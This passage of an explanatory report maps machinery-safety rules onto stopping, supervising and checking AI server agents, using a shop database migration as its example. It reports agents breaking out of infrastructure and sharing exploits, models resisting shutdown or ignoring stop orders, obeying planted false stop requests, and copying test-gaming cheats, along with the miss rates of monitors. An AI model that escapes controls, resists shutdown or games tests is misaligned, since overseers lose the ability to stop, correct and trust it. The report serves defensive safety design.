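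This is convincing as a statement of the goal but less helpful as a method. The clause on malicious attempts covers third parties, and an agent is not a third party to the system it runs, since it already has access through credentials its owner gave it. When OpenAI's agents left their first notes, they were using a shared account for a service they had permission to use, so there was no intrusion to withstand. The evidence the machine collects is also less reliable if the suspected component can alter it.

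The clauses on faults have a different weakness, because engineers check compliance using methods meant for faults that do not adapt. If two locks each fail once in a thousand attempts for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same attempt about once in a million. But an agent looking for a way out can work on the first lock until it opens, then start on the second. It can also leave its results for other agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds. Together, agents are likely to get out through a gap that a single operator would almost never find.

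Security engineers have methods for dealing with intruders who are already inside, such as separate layers of defence and test attacks on their own systems. OpenAI's report recommends both. An operator of software agents would have to take these methods from computer security, because Annex III does not include them.

This does not mean that the shop's agent is likely to attack anyone. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of circumstances, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

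But one of those circumstances is common in server maintenance. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of them were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for openings mainly where they could not finish the job in the permitted way, just as factory workers bridge a gate switch to clear a fault. ISO 14119's first measure may therefore work on agents too. The shop can give its agent a permitted way to report that a task is impossible under its current access, and ensure that nobody counts the report as a failure.

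## Stopping and supervising an autonomous system

Interlocks and light curtains stop a machine when a specific event occurs, like a gate opening. People also need to stop machines for reasons that no sensor detects, such as an odd noise from a robot arm. Section 1.2.4 of Annex III sets out the stop controls that machines must have.

### Normal, operational and emergency stops

The press cell needs a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete standstill. Each workstation also needs a control that stops some or all of the cell's functions, depending on the hazards. Stop controls have priority over start controls, so if one operator hits start while another hits stop, the cell stops. Once the arm and the press are still, the cell must cut the energy to their motors.

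An operational stop leaves the energy on. The engineering firm might use one when the arm has to hold its position while waiting for new blanks. Because a powered motor can still move, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

The emergency stop, usually a red button, is for actual or impending danger. It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode, including one that lets a technician move the arm with the gate open. Once pressed, the button stays engaged until someone releases it, and the machine restarts only when someone then presses start. The cell's stop controls must also be able to halt conveyors and other machines that work with it if their continued operation could be dangerous.

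The European Union calls emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". They work only if someone notices the danger and acts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident near Boston in February 2026. An escalator caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

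The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, explains the three types:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled standstill and then removes the power.
- Category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, according to a drive manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. Cutting the power immediately is not always safer. Perez explains that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so operators shut the process down in a set order.

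### Stopping a database migration halfway

The online shop no longer lets its server agent restructure customer tables. Suppose an administrator gives the agent permission for one night so that it can move 41,000 customer records into a new table. The agent copies them in batches of 1,000, and the website uses the new record for each customer already moved. The agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, to tidy up the addresses, and schedules a job to delete the old table at 4 a.m. At 2 a.m., after 20 batches, the administrator notices that the new records have no postcodes.

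The agent has no single power supply to cut. The administrator can take several steps, and each leaves something running.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's program | New commands from the agent | A command the database is already executing, the subagent, the four o'clock job |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New logins | Database sessions that are already open |
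| Close those sessions | The batch in progress | The subagent and the job, if they use another account |
| Cancel queued jobs | The deletion of the old table | Work already handed to outside services |

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server its program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the processors beneath them, and the electricity supply. Halting the agent at any one of these places leaves part of the system's work unaffected. Even cutting the power may only corrupt the logs, while messages already sent still take effect elsewhere.

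Annex III's maintenance rules deal with a similar problem. A machine must have a means of isolating it from all its energy sources, and any energy left in its circuits, such as compressed air, must be able to dissipate without risk to people. The scheduled deletion resembles stored energy because it can do damage hours after the agent has stopped. Some circuits may stay connected, for instance to hold parts or protect information, and the shop should likewise keep the database, backups and logs running.

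The equivalent of a category 0 stop would take all four steps at once. A database normally undoes an interrupted transaction, so no batch would remain half copied. But 20,000 customers would still have records without postcodes, and the website would keep using those records. A category 1 stop would first switch those customers back to their old records, keeping any changes they had made overnight, and then cut off the agent.

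A robot arm usually brakes with the motors that move it, so a controlled stop has to leave them powered even if their controller has malfunctioned. The shop has an advantage over the engineering firm because it can cut off the agent at once and let a separate script, with its own credentials, put the database in order. An engineer has to write and test that script before the migration begins. A category 2 stop, in which the agent pauses but keeps its access, would suit a routine check of a few addresses, but not a case where the administrator suspects that the agent is damaging data.

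The arm's safe state might be standing still with the gripper closed. The migration is in a safe state when every customer has one complete record, the website uses it, and nothing running or waiting could change it unexpectedly. At two o'clock, the shop can reach this state easily because it still has the old table. After the deletion at four, it would have to close the website and restore a backup. The shop should therefore define a safe state for each stage and let nobody delete the old table until a person has checked the new one.

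The stop can reach linked equipment only if there is an up-to-date list of what the agent has started. The gateway, the program that checks the agent's tool calls, could issue every subagent a credential that expires with the main agent's. It could also run all scheduled jobs itself and check for a stop before each one. If the agent can use a server's own scheduler instead, the gateway will have no record of the job.

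Many servers automatically restart programs that crash. If the agent is set up this way, it may be running again within seconds of someone ending it, and may continue the migration from its notes. The stop therefore has to be a setting outside the agent that blocks every start until an administrator clears it. As with the red button, clearing the setting should not start anything.

The model can also become unavailable without anyone at the shop shutting it off. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. For an agent built on Fable 5, this would have been like a power failure, which Annex III says must not cause a machine to create a hazard. The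 clean-up script must therefore work without the model.

### What agent products and proposed laws provide

Developers publish little about how to stop their agents. Perez cites a review of thirty deployed agents that found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and almost nothing about stop features. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying or withholding development or release, but not halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own products comes closer to machinery practice because it requires developers to describe how they would roll back a release and how long the rollback would take to reach every endpoint.

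The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act neither defines that state nor explains how a system reaches it. This matters in the migration because a stop that is harmless at two o'clock would leave the shop without usable addresses after four.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to the model, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a serious incident. The bill would also preserve the model and its operating data, but it does not specify the sequence of the measures or cover the servers on which customers run their agents. An order could stop the shop's agent without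 anyone having corrected the customer records. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would at least have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Perez proposes requiring whoever controls each of the six places to maintain a working stop there. This is close to Annex III's rule on linked equipment, except that several companies would have to coordinate. Perez also analysed 1,213 reported AI incidents and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the reason was usually a lack of legal authority, but for agents it was usually a lack of technical means. Two language models did most of the classification, and their ratings of system autonomy were among the least reliable, so the result for agents is tentative.

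### Experiments on whether models comply

Revoking a credential works regardless of what the model does next, but the model's behaviour matters if an operator stops the agent by sending it a message or if the agent can access the stop mechanism.

In the best-known experiment, the agent was able to interfere with its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve mathematics problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

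An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that this instruction took priority over all others. According to Perez, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message.

Thorstad doubts that these results support predictions of catastrophe. The study used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the clearer instructions came from one model. In a follow-up test, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them, which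 is hard to explain if they were trying to preserve themselves.

Given these criticisms, confusion about which instruction took priority is a more likely explanation than a general drive to survive. The criticisms are less reassuring about the stop itself, because an emergency stop has to work when a frightened administrator types two words and gives no reason.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserted short requests to stop into 150 recorded agent sessions and tested how seven models responded. Fifty sessions came from a code-repair benchmark, 50 from a command-line benchmark, and 50 from real developers' conversations. The experiment tried six wordings at ten positions in each session, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the system to check the operator's digital signature.

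Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of the code-repair tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests on developers' conversations. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tests. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three kinds of test.

Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the task. One responded to a warning that its budget was nearly used up by hurrying, although the warning included an order to stop. In most benchmark failures, the model issued its next command without stating a refusal, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

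In smaller runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on command-line work rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because an unsigned stop order could come from an attacker. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false stop request in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it 26 of 32 times and Fable 5 only once. Obeying a false request can be harmful. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

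The experiment was limited because the commands never ran and the models had no opportunity to disable a stop mechanism or talk an operator out of using it. Outside judges also found the benchmark sessions easy to recognise as tests, though they rated the developers' conversations about as test-like as genuine ones. The results still favour a signed stop request over a plain one. The shop can use a signed request to let the agent finish tidily, but it relies on the stop at the gateway, which also has to verify who sent the order. Annex III similarly requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units.

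### The supervisor of an autonomous machine

The factory might also buy a driverless vehicle that brings blanks to the press cell. Under Annex III, this vehicle counts as autonomous mobile machinery if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. The vehicle must operate inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles around it, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

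Where relevant, the vehicle must also have a supervisory function, which sends information to a person elsewhere and lets that person give limited orders. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but while the function is active, it must show completely and accurately what the vehicle is doing and alert the supervisor when someone needs to intervene. The vehicle must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

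The supervisor may only stop the vehicle, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisory function must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition would prevent a remote stop when the camera fails. It makes much more sense for starting and moving the vehicle, so a version for software agents should exempt stopping.

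The vehicle must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following an order. If the supervisor starts it while someone is standing in its path, its own sensors must prevent a collision. This part of the rule carries over well to software agents. The shop's gateway and database permissions should work whether or not anyone is watching, and an administrator's order to continue should not switch them off.

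Limiting the orders people can give a running agent would change how they use it. The administrator who noticed the missing postcodes could not tell the agent to add them and keep going. They would have to stop the migration, correct the task, check the new plan and start again. This would be tiresome for someone who is writing code with an agent and corrects it every few minutes, but it is sensible for a live database, where a hurried instruction from someone who sees only part of the problem can cause another.

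The requirement to see the working area would forbid more. The shop can display each command and its result, but often cannot see what an outside service does with a task the agent sends it. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent could use only services that report back. It also could not work overnight unless the supervisory function was active, which would prevent much of the work the shop bought it to do. The shop might let an unsupervised agent restart crashed services but not migrate data. This policy would be looser than Annex III, but defensible if the permitted actions are easy to reverse.

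To enforce the rule, the shop could adapt a requirement for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. The gateway could renew the agent's credentials every five minutes, but only while a supervisor's console is connected. This would not prove that anyone is looking at the console.

### How many agents one person can follow

Annex III does not say how many machines one supervisor may oversee. For software agents, the number depends mainly on what the administrator has to do. An administrator who needs ten seconds to understand each command cannot keep up with even one agent that issues a command every five seconds. An administrator who only responds to alerts can supervise more agents. If each agent raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes fifteen minutes to resolve, eight agents will fill the administrator's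 whole day.

Even eight is optimistic, because alerts do not arrive evenly. A faulty update could make all eight agents raise alerts at once, and the last would then wait an hour and three-quarters for attention. Agents that raise an alert should therefore stop in a safe state until someone responds.

Research on automation suggests that people are poorly suited to watching for rare failures. In the studies that Perez reviews, attention declines when a process seldom needs intervention, and people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. People who notice a problem may also fail to act on it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alarm before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue.

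Annex III's ergonomic principles include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that relies on an administrator staring at scrolling commands would conflict with that principle. The UK AI Security Institute found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Software can do some of the monitoring. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At five seconds a step, that is roughly 18 seconds' warning. An administrator supervising eight agents would probably not open the right window in that time, but a program could stop the agent and call the administrator, who can take as long as necessary to decide whether to let it restart.

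## How reliable a safety function must be

An interlock that has failed without anyone noticing protects nobody. ISO 13849-1, the international standard on safety-related control systems for machines, therefore requires a safety function to be more reliable when the risk it has to reduce is greater.

### From risk to a performance level

The engineering firm has to judge three things about each hazard on the press cell: the severity of the injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024, *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*). Each has two possible values, and the combination determines the required performance level, from a to e, with e the most demanding.

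The firm's risk assessment for the closing press already lists a permanent injury and almost no chance of escape. If clearing each hourly jam takes five minutes, the operator's hand is within reach of the press for a twelfth of the shift, which is frequent enough to make the result level e. A technician who teaches the arm a new position once a week faces a severe injury but is rarely exposed. The result is level c at reduced speed, because the technician can step aside, and level d at full speed, because stepping aside is hardly possible. A falling blank causes a cut that heals. If people rarely stand near its path but could not dodge it, the result is level b.

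The firm may use another method, because the annex with this procedure is only informative, according to DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary on the current edition. The standard also does not prescribe levels for particular applications, according to iTeh's *EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023), a retailer's summary.

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. A broken wire that stops the arm unnecessarily does not count.

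| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, in continuous operation | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The last column comes from IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machine control systems that grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Its risk assessment adds a fourth factor, the likelihood of the hazardous event. IEC 62061 builds on the general standard IEC 61508, which has four levels, but stops at SIL 3 because, according to Klüver and colleagues, machine hazards never cause catastrophic events.

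### Two switches on one gate

The gate in the fence has to stop the press, so it needs level e. Suppose the firm starts with a single channel: a switch on the gate, an input on the safety controller and a relay that cuts power to the motors. If this channel fails dangerously once in 50 years (438,000 hours) on average, its dangerous failure rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is level c, and level e requires a rate at least 23 times lower.

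The firm adds a second channel, with its own switch, input and relay. Either channel can stop the cell on its own, so both must fail before anyone is in danger. This redundancy works well only if somebody finds out when one channel has failed. Otherwise the cell may run for years with only one working channel.

The controller detects a fault by comparing the two signals whenever the gate opens. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024), a supplier's data sheet, gives the standard's thresholds as 60% for low coverage, 90% for medium and 99% for high. On this cell, the operator opens the gate for each jam, so the comparison happens about once an hour. If people opened the gate only once a year, a fault could stay hidden for a year.

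In a common-cause failure, a single event disables both channels. Coolant may corrode both switches, a badly hung gate may bend both actuators, or a forklift may crush the conduit that holds both cables.

A simplified version of the calculation in IEC 62061 combines the three ideas:

dangerous failures per hour ≈ (1 − DC) × λ² × T + β × λ

Here λ is the failure rate of one channel, DC the diagnostic coverage, T the service life of 20 years (175,200 hours), and β the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. The first term covers separate failures of the two channels. The probability that one channel has an undetected fault grows from zero to (1 − DC) × λ × T over the machine's life, so it averages half of that, and the other channel then fails at the rate λ. Either channel may fail first, which doubles the combined rate and cancels the half. The formula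 leaves out the short time before a test finds a detectable fault.

| Design | Two separate failures | Common cause | Total per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two channels, DC 90%, β 2% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two channels, DC 99%, β 2% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Two channels, DC 99%, β 10% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 22.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

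With good diagnostics, common causes account for most of the gate's remaining failures, even though they account for only one in fifty component failures. If that share rises to one in ten, the gate drops back to level d, and adding a third identical switch would hardly help. The firm would do better to run the cables separately and combine a mechanical switch with a magnetic one.

To reach a level, the maker must meet the required number and also take measures against systematic failures, such as programming errors. NewTec, a German consultancy, lists these measures among the inputs to the calculation. Klüver and colleagues explain that two identical channels offer little protection against systematic failures, since both contain the same mistake. Engineers reduce this danger through diversity, for example by using different circuits and having different people develop each channel.

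### Errors that depend on the input

A switch wears out with use, so an hourly failure rate describes it reasonably well. Even so, iTeh's *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a technical report on calculating these rates, warns that one common method assumes constant failure rates and that users must check whether this is true of their system.

A learned function's failure rate per hour depends on both the function and the way people work in the factory that uses it. Suppose the camera system that detects people near a press misses one in a thousand people who kneel half hidden behind the stack of blanks, and almost nobody else. If technicians kneel there 20 times a shift, that makes 4,400 occasions in 220 shifts and about four misses a year. In a factory where nobody kneels there, the same network on the same hardware misses almost nobody. The errors were all present when training ended, and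 when they appear depends only on the inputs.

The usual remedies also work less well. A second copy of the network makes the same mistake on the same image, so β is 100%. Taking thirty images a second adds little if the technician stays in the same posture for all of them. Diagnostics also have trouble detecting errors, because a wrong answer looks like a right one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report also published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving incorrect but confident outputs. It also cites research that found deep neural networks fairly insensitive to random bit errors in the hardware. The random hardware faults that the table of circuits covers are therefore the smaller part of the problem.

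Inspecting the code does not help much either. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal operation nobody can analyse, and that this includes most trained networks. Statistical evaluation is possible in theory, but its use for safety-related software is controversial.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

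TR 5469 offers a way to sort the cases. It contains guidance and no requirements, and it covers only guards and protective devices, the second of the three steps of risk reduction. It assigns the technology to one of three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
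- Class III: no known set of methods achieves a sufficient reduction of risk.

It then asks what the AI does. The examples below apply its levels to the press cell and the server agent.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can decide automatically | Person detector that stops the arm; vetting model that blocks an agent's commands |
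| A2 | Works inside such a system without deciding | Model that reports wear in the gate switches |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the system, whose function can (B1) or cannot (B2) then decide automatically | Coding model that helps to write the gateway's rules |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Path planner whose routes cause more jams, so that people open the gate more often |
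| D | Stands outside and cannot affect it, because of separation | Agent confined to an isolated environment |

Class I technology may be used at any level under existing standards, while class II technology must meet extra requirements at levels A to C. Class III technology may be used only at level D. A model may keep learning during operation only at level D, which rules out a person detector that updates itself. Whether a learned safety function also needs an outside examiner is a separate legal question.

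A language model that vets commands probably belongs in class III today, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible command or trace a particular answer to a part of the model that an engineer could test separately. Under this scheme, the online shop could not rely on such a model as its safeguard, but it could still run its server agent at level D as long as the isolation holds.

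KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* criticises the scheme for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system and its application. A model that protects old log files gets the same level as one that protects medical records. KAN also reports disagreement about the classes because they depend solely on compliance with present or future functional safety standards.

Ladkin objects to the picture of AI behind TR 5469, in which a model holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm draws on it, for instance to make a prediction. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network instead adjusted the commands to the aircraft's controls, so that a pilot could keep flying after damage to some control surfaces. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations do not apply as they stand to such designs. The paper does not cover language models, but the objection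 seems to apply to a server agent too, because it also issues commands instead of predictions.

A technical specification with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The specification was still a draft when Reynolds & Moore (2026), a functional safety consultancy, announced a webinar about it for 30 June.

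According to the summary of the first part in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the specification covers three situations: AI works within a safety-related function, conventional functions keep an AI system safe, or developers use AI to design and verify safety functions. Users are to apply the specification together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says it also includes general considerations on security threats and specific details on machine learning. ELISA (2026), a project on open-source software in safety applications, mentions in its slides an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

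Kindermann (2025) is head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and belongs to the group working on these rules. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann wrote in October 2025 that anyone defending the use of AI in safety at that time would be asked why they took the risk. Kindermann added that at some point people might instead be asked why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

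### A simple monitor around a learned component

TR 5469 recommends designing the system to tolerate the model's failures over only improving the model. One option is a conventional controller that takes over, or cuts the power, when a monitor detects an unsafe state. Another is a "safety cage", in which a conventional function limits what the learned part can make the system do. A third is to use several models and combine their outputs by voting.

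In Mattiuzzo and colleagues' example of a cage, a robot uses machine learning to work out how to stack parts of varying size on a pallet. The machine's design enforces fixed limits on the dimensions and weight of the load, whatever arrangement the model chooses. As with the laser cutting machine, the maker must also cap how often the model may reach those limits.

The reliability requirement then applies to the limiter. If the limiter meets the required performance level, the firm doesn't need a failure rate for the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, whose safety levels run from A to D, the strictest. It pairs an AI component responsible for a level D function with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level, such as B, and a verified way to reach a safe state. It is doubtful that the lower level is enough for the monitor if the AI component has no proven reliability.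 ISO 26262 lets two level B parts share a level D function, but both need evidence, and without any for the AI component, the monitor has to meet level D on its own.

Limits also have to allow for momentum. At 2 metres per second, the arm in the press cell travels about 60 centimetres during the half second it needs to stop, so the monitor has to intervene that far before the boundary. But if the firm sets the limits too tightly, the model can do little except follow them, and TR 5469 warns that this removes the benefit of using a model.

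For the server agent, the database could reject any statement that changes more than 100 customer records. An agent that mistakes the live table for an old copy might still delete the table in batches of 100, so the limit must also apply to the day's total. Enforcing this limit requires no understanding of the agent's plans, and a programmer can test it thoroughly. But the agent could still delete 80 records that it should have kept. Catching that may take a learned checker, and the evidence that a learned checker is reliable comes mostly from testing.

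### What failure-free testing can show

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A tester who has seen no failure in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

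The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for level d, the firm needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A single cell would have to run day and night for 342 years, or a hundred cells for almost three and a half years. Level e takes ten times as long. If one dangerous failure occurs, level d requires about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

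Makers of switches avoid this by testing components until they fail and calculating the reliability of the whole from the results, as in the gate circuit. This method doesn't work for a learned function, because its reliability does not follow from the reliability of its parts. Simulation allows many more trials, including ones too dangerous to stage. But a simulator covers only the situations its builders thought of, and its images have to resemble those the camera will record.

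The trials must also be representative and independent. A million images of one technician on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to a million. TR 5469 lists the similarity of test data to real inputs as a key assumption behind any such statistic. It suggests including rare events with severe consequences more often in the data than they occur in practice. This gives testers more information about the dangerous cases, but they must correct for the altered mix before quoting an overall rate.

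For an agent, a rate per action makes more sense than a rate per hour. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such measures, including the rate of unsafe actions, as evidence for a functional safety analysis where one applies.

### Two checkers for one agent

Suppose the server agent and its subagents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are hazardous. That is 3,650 hazardous actions a year, and a checker that misses 1% of them lets about 37 through.

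The shop adds a second checker with the same miss rate. If the two err independently, both miss the same hazardous action 0.01% of the time, and about 0.4 hazardous actions a year get through, or one in just under three years. If instead 10% of each checker's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, these shared misses let through 0.1% of hazardous actions, and independent double misses add about 0.008%. The total is then about four a year, so a modest common cause removes most of the second channel's benefit, as it did on the gate.

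Even the good case is poor by machine standards. An average of 0.4 a year is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within the range of level a and below any SIL. Four a year is too many even for level a. The comparison is rough, since the levels are for failures that can injure people, and losing an order history is less serious than an injury. Kindermann mentions the view that rules should not be too strict below SIL 1, but would still ask for managed requirements, controlled configurations and solid proof that the concept works.

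To reach level d with this agent, the shop would need a combined miss rate of about 2.4 in a million. Demonstrating that rate takes around 1.25 million hazardous test actions without a miss. Removing permissions so that only one action a day is hazardous is far easier, and reduces every figure above by a factor of ten.

False alarms limit how strict a checker can be. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside 10 real ones. An administrator who reviews them will find that 99 in 100 were unnecessary, which encourages them to approve actions without reading them. Using two checkers that can each block an action nearly doubles the number of false alarms.

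Measured miss rates differ widely. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the automatic check in Claude Code missed 11%. At that rate, about 400 of the agent's 3,650 hazardous actions would get through each year. In experiments by Vaid (2026), described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 pieces of cheating code, a miss rate of 0.6%, which would let through 21 actions a year. With so few cases, however, the true rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, or about 100 actions a year.

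The two tests used different material, so they do not show that either checker is better. Vaid's main results also omit how often the reviewer rejected honest code. A reviewer that rejected everything would never miss a cheat, so the shop cannot judge from the miss rate alone whether it could work with such a checker.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid mainly studied how agents influence one another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected value. An agent that could not finish honestly was supposed to abort and explain why.

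Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code, and an automatic check labelled all code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures show that assuming independence can greatly understate the risk of a whole team cheating. If four agents each cheat independently with a probability of 7%, all four do so in about one case in 42,000. Suppose instead that one agent starts, which happens in a quarter of such teams, and each of the other three follows with a probability of 94%. The whole team then cheats in roughly one in five of all such teams. The second calculation is crude, because it assumes that the check accepts the first cheat and that every agent sees it. Still, a tester who examined agents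 singly and assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of thousands.

The AI reviewer rejected nearly all of the cheats, but they stayed in the record, labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it still cheated. The share of agents who copied an accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, and the code gave them a method they might not have found alone.

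Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. With warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Several facts limit how far this generalizes. Four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of trap. In the large networks, the habit did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

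Real incidents suggest the same, but other causes are hard to rule out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds that undesired behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through their improvised message board. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to influence than other agents.

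The experiments concern the agents that do the work, and Vaid did not measure whether two checkers miss the same things, but the results still matter for the checkers. The calculation for the shop treated the 10 hazardous actions a day as separate events. If agents copy from one another, the shop may instead get hundreds of versions of one hazardous action within an hour. A learned checker's errors depend on the input, so a checker that misses the first version may well miss most of the others. The worst day could then become much worse even if the yearly average stayed the same. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping blocked commands out of any log the agents read, although Vaid leaves it to future research whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

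Using a different model as the second checker is the obvious form of diversity. TR 5469 recommends several others, including different development teams, training data and labelling rules. How much any of these helps is hard to predict. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of the pattern with Opus 5.5. The shop would have to measure the benefit by giving both checkers the same hazardous actions and counting those that both miss. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 cases without a joint miss to show a joint miss rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show one below 0.01%, the rate expected if the checkers' misses were independent.

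### Ordinary inputs and deliberate attacks
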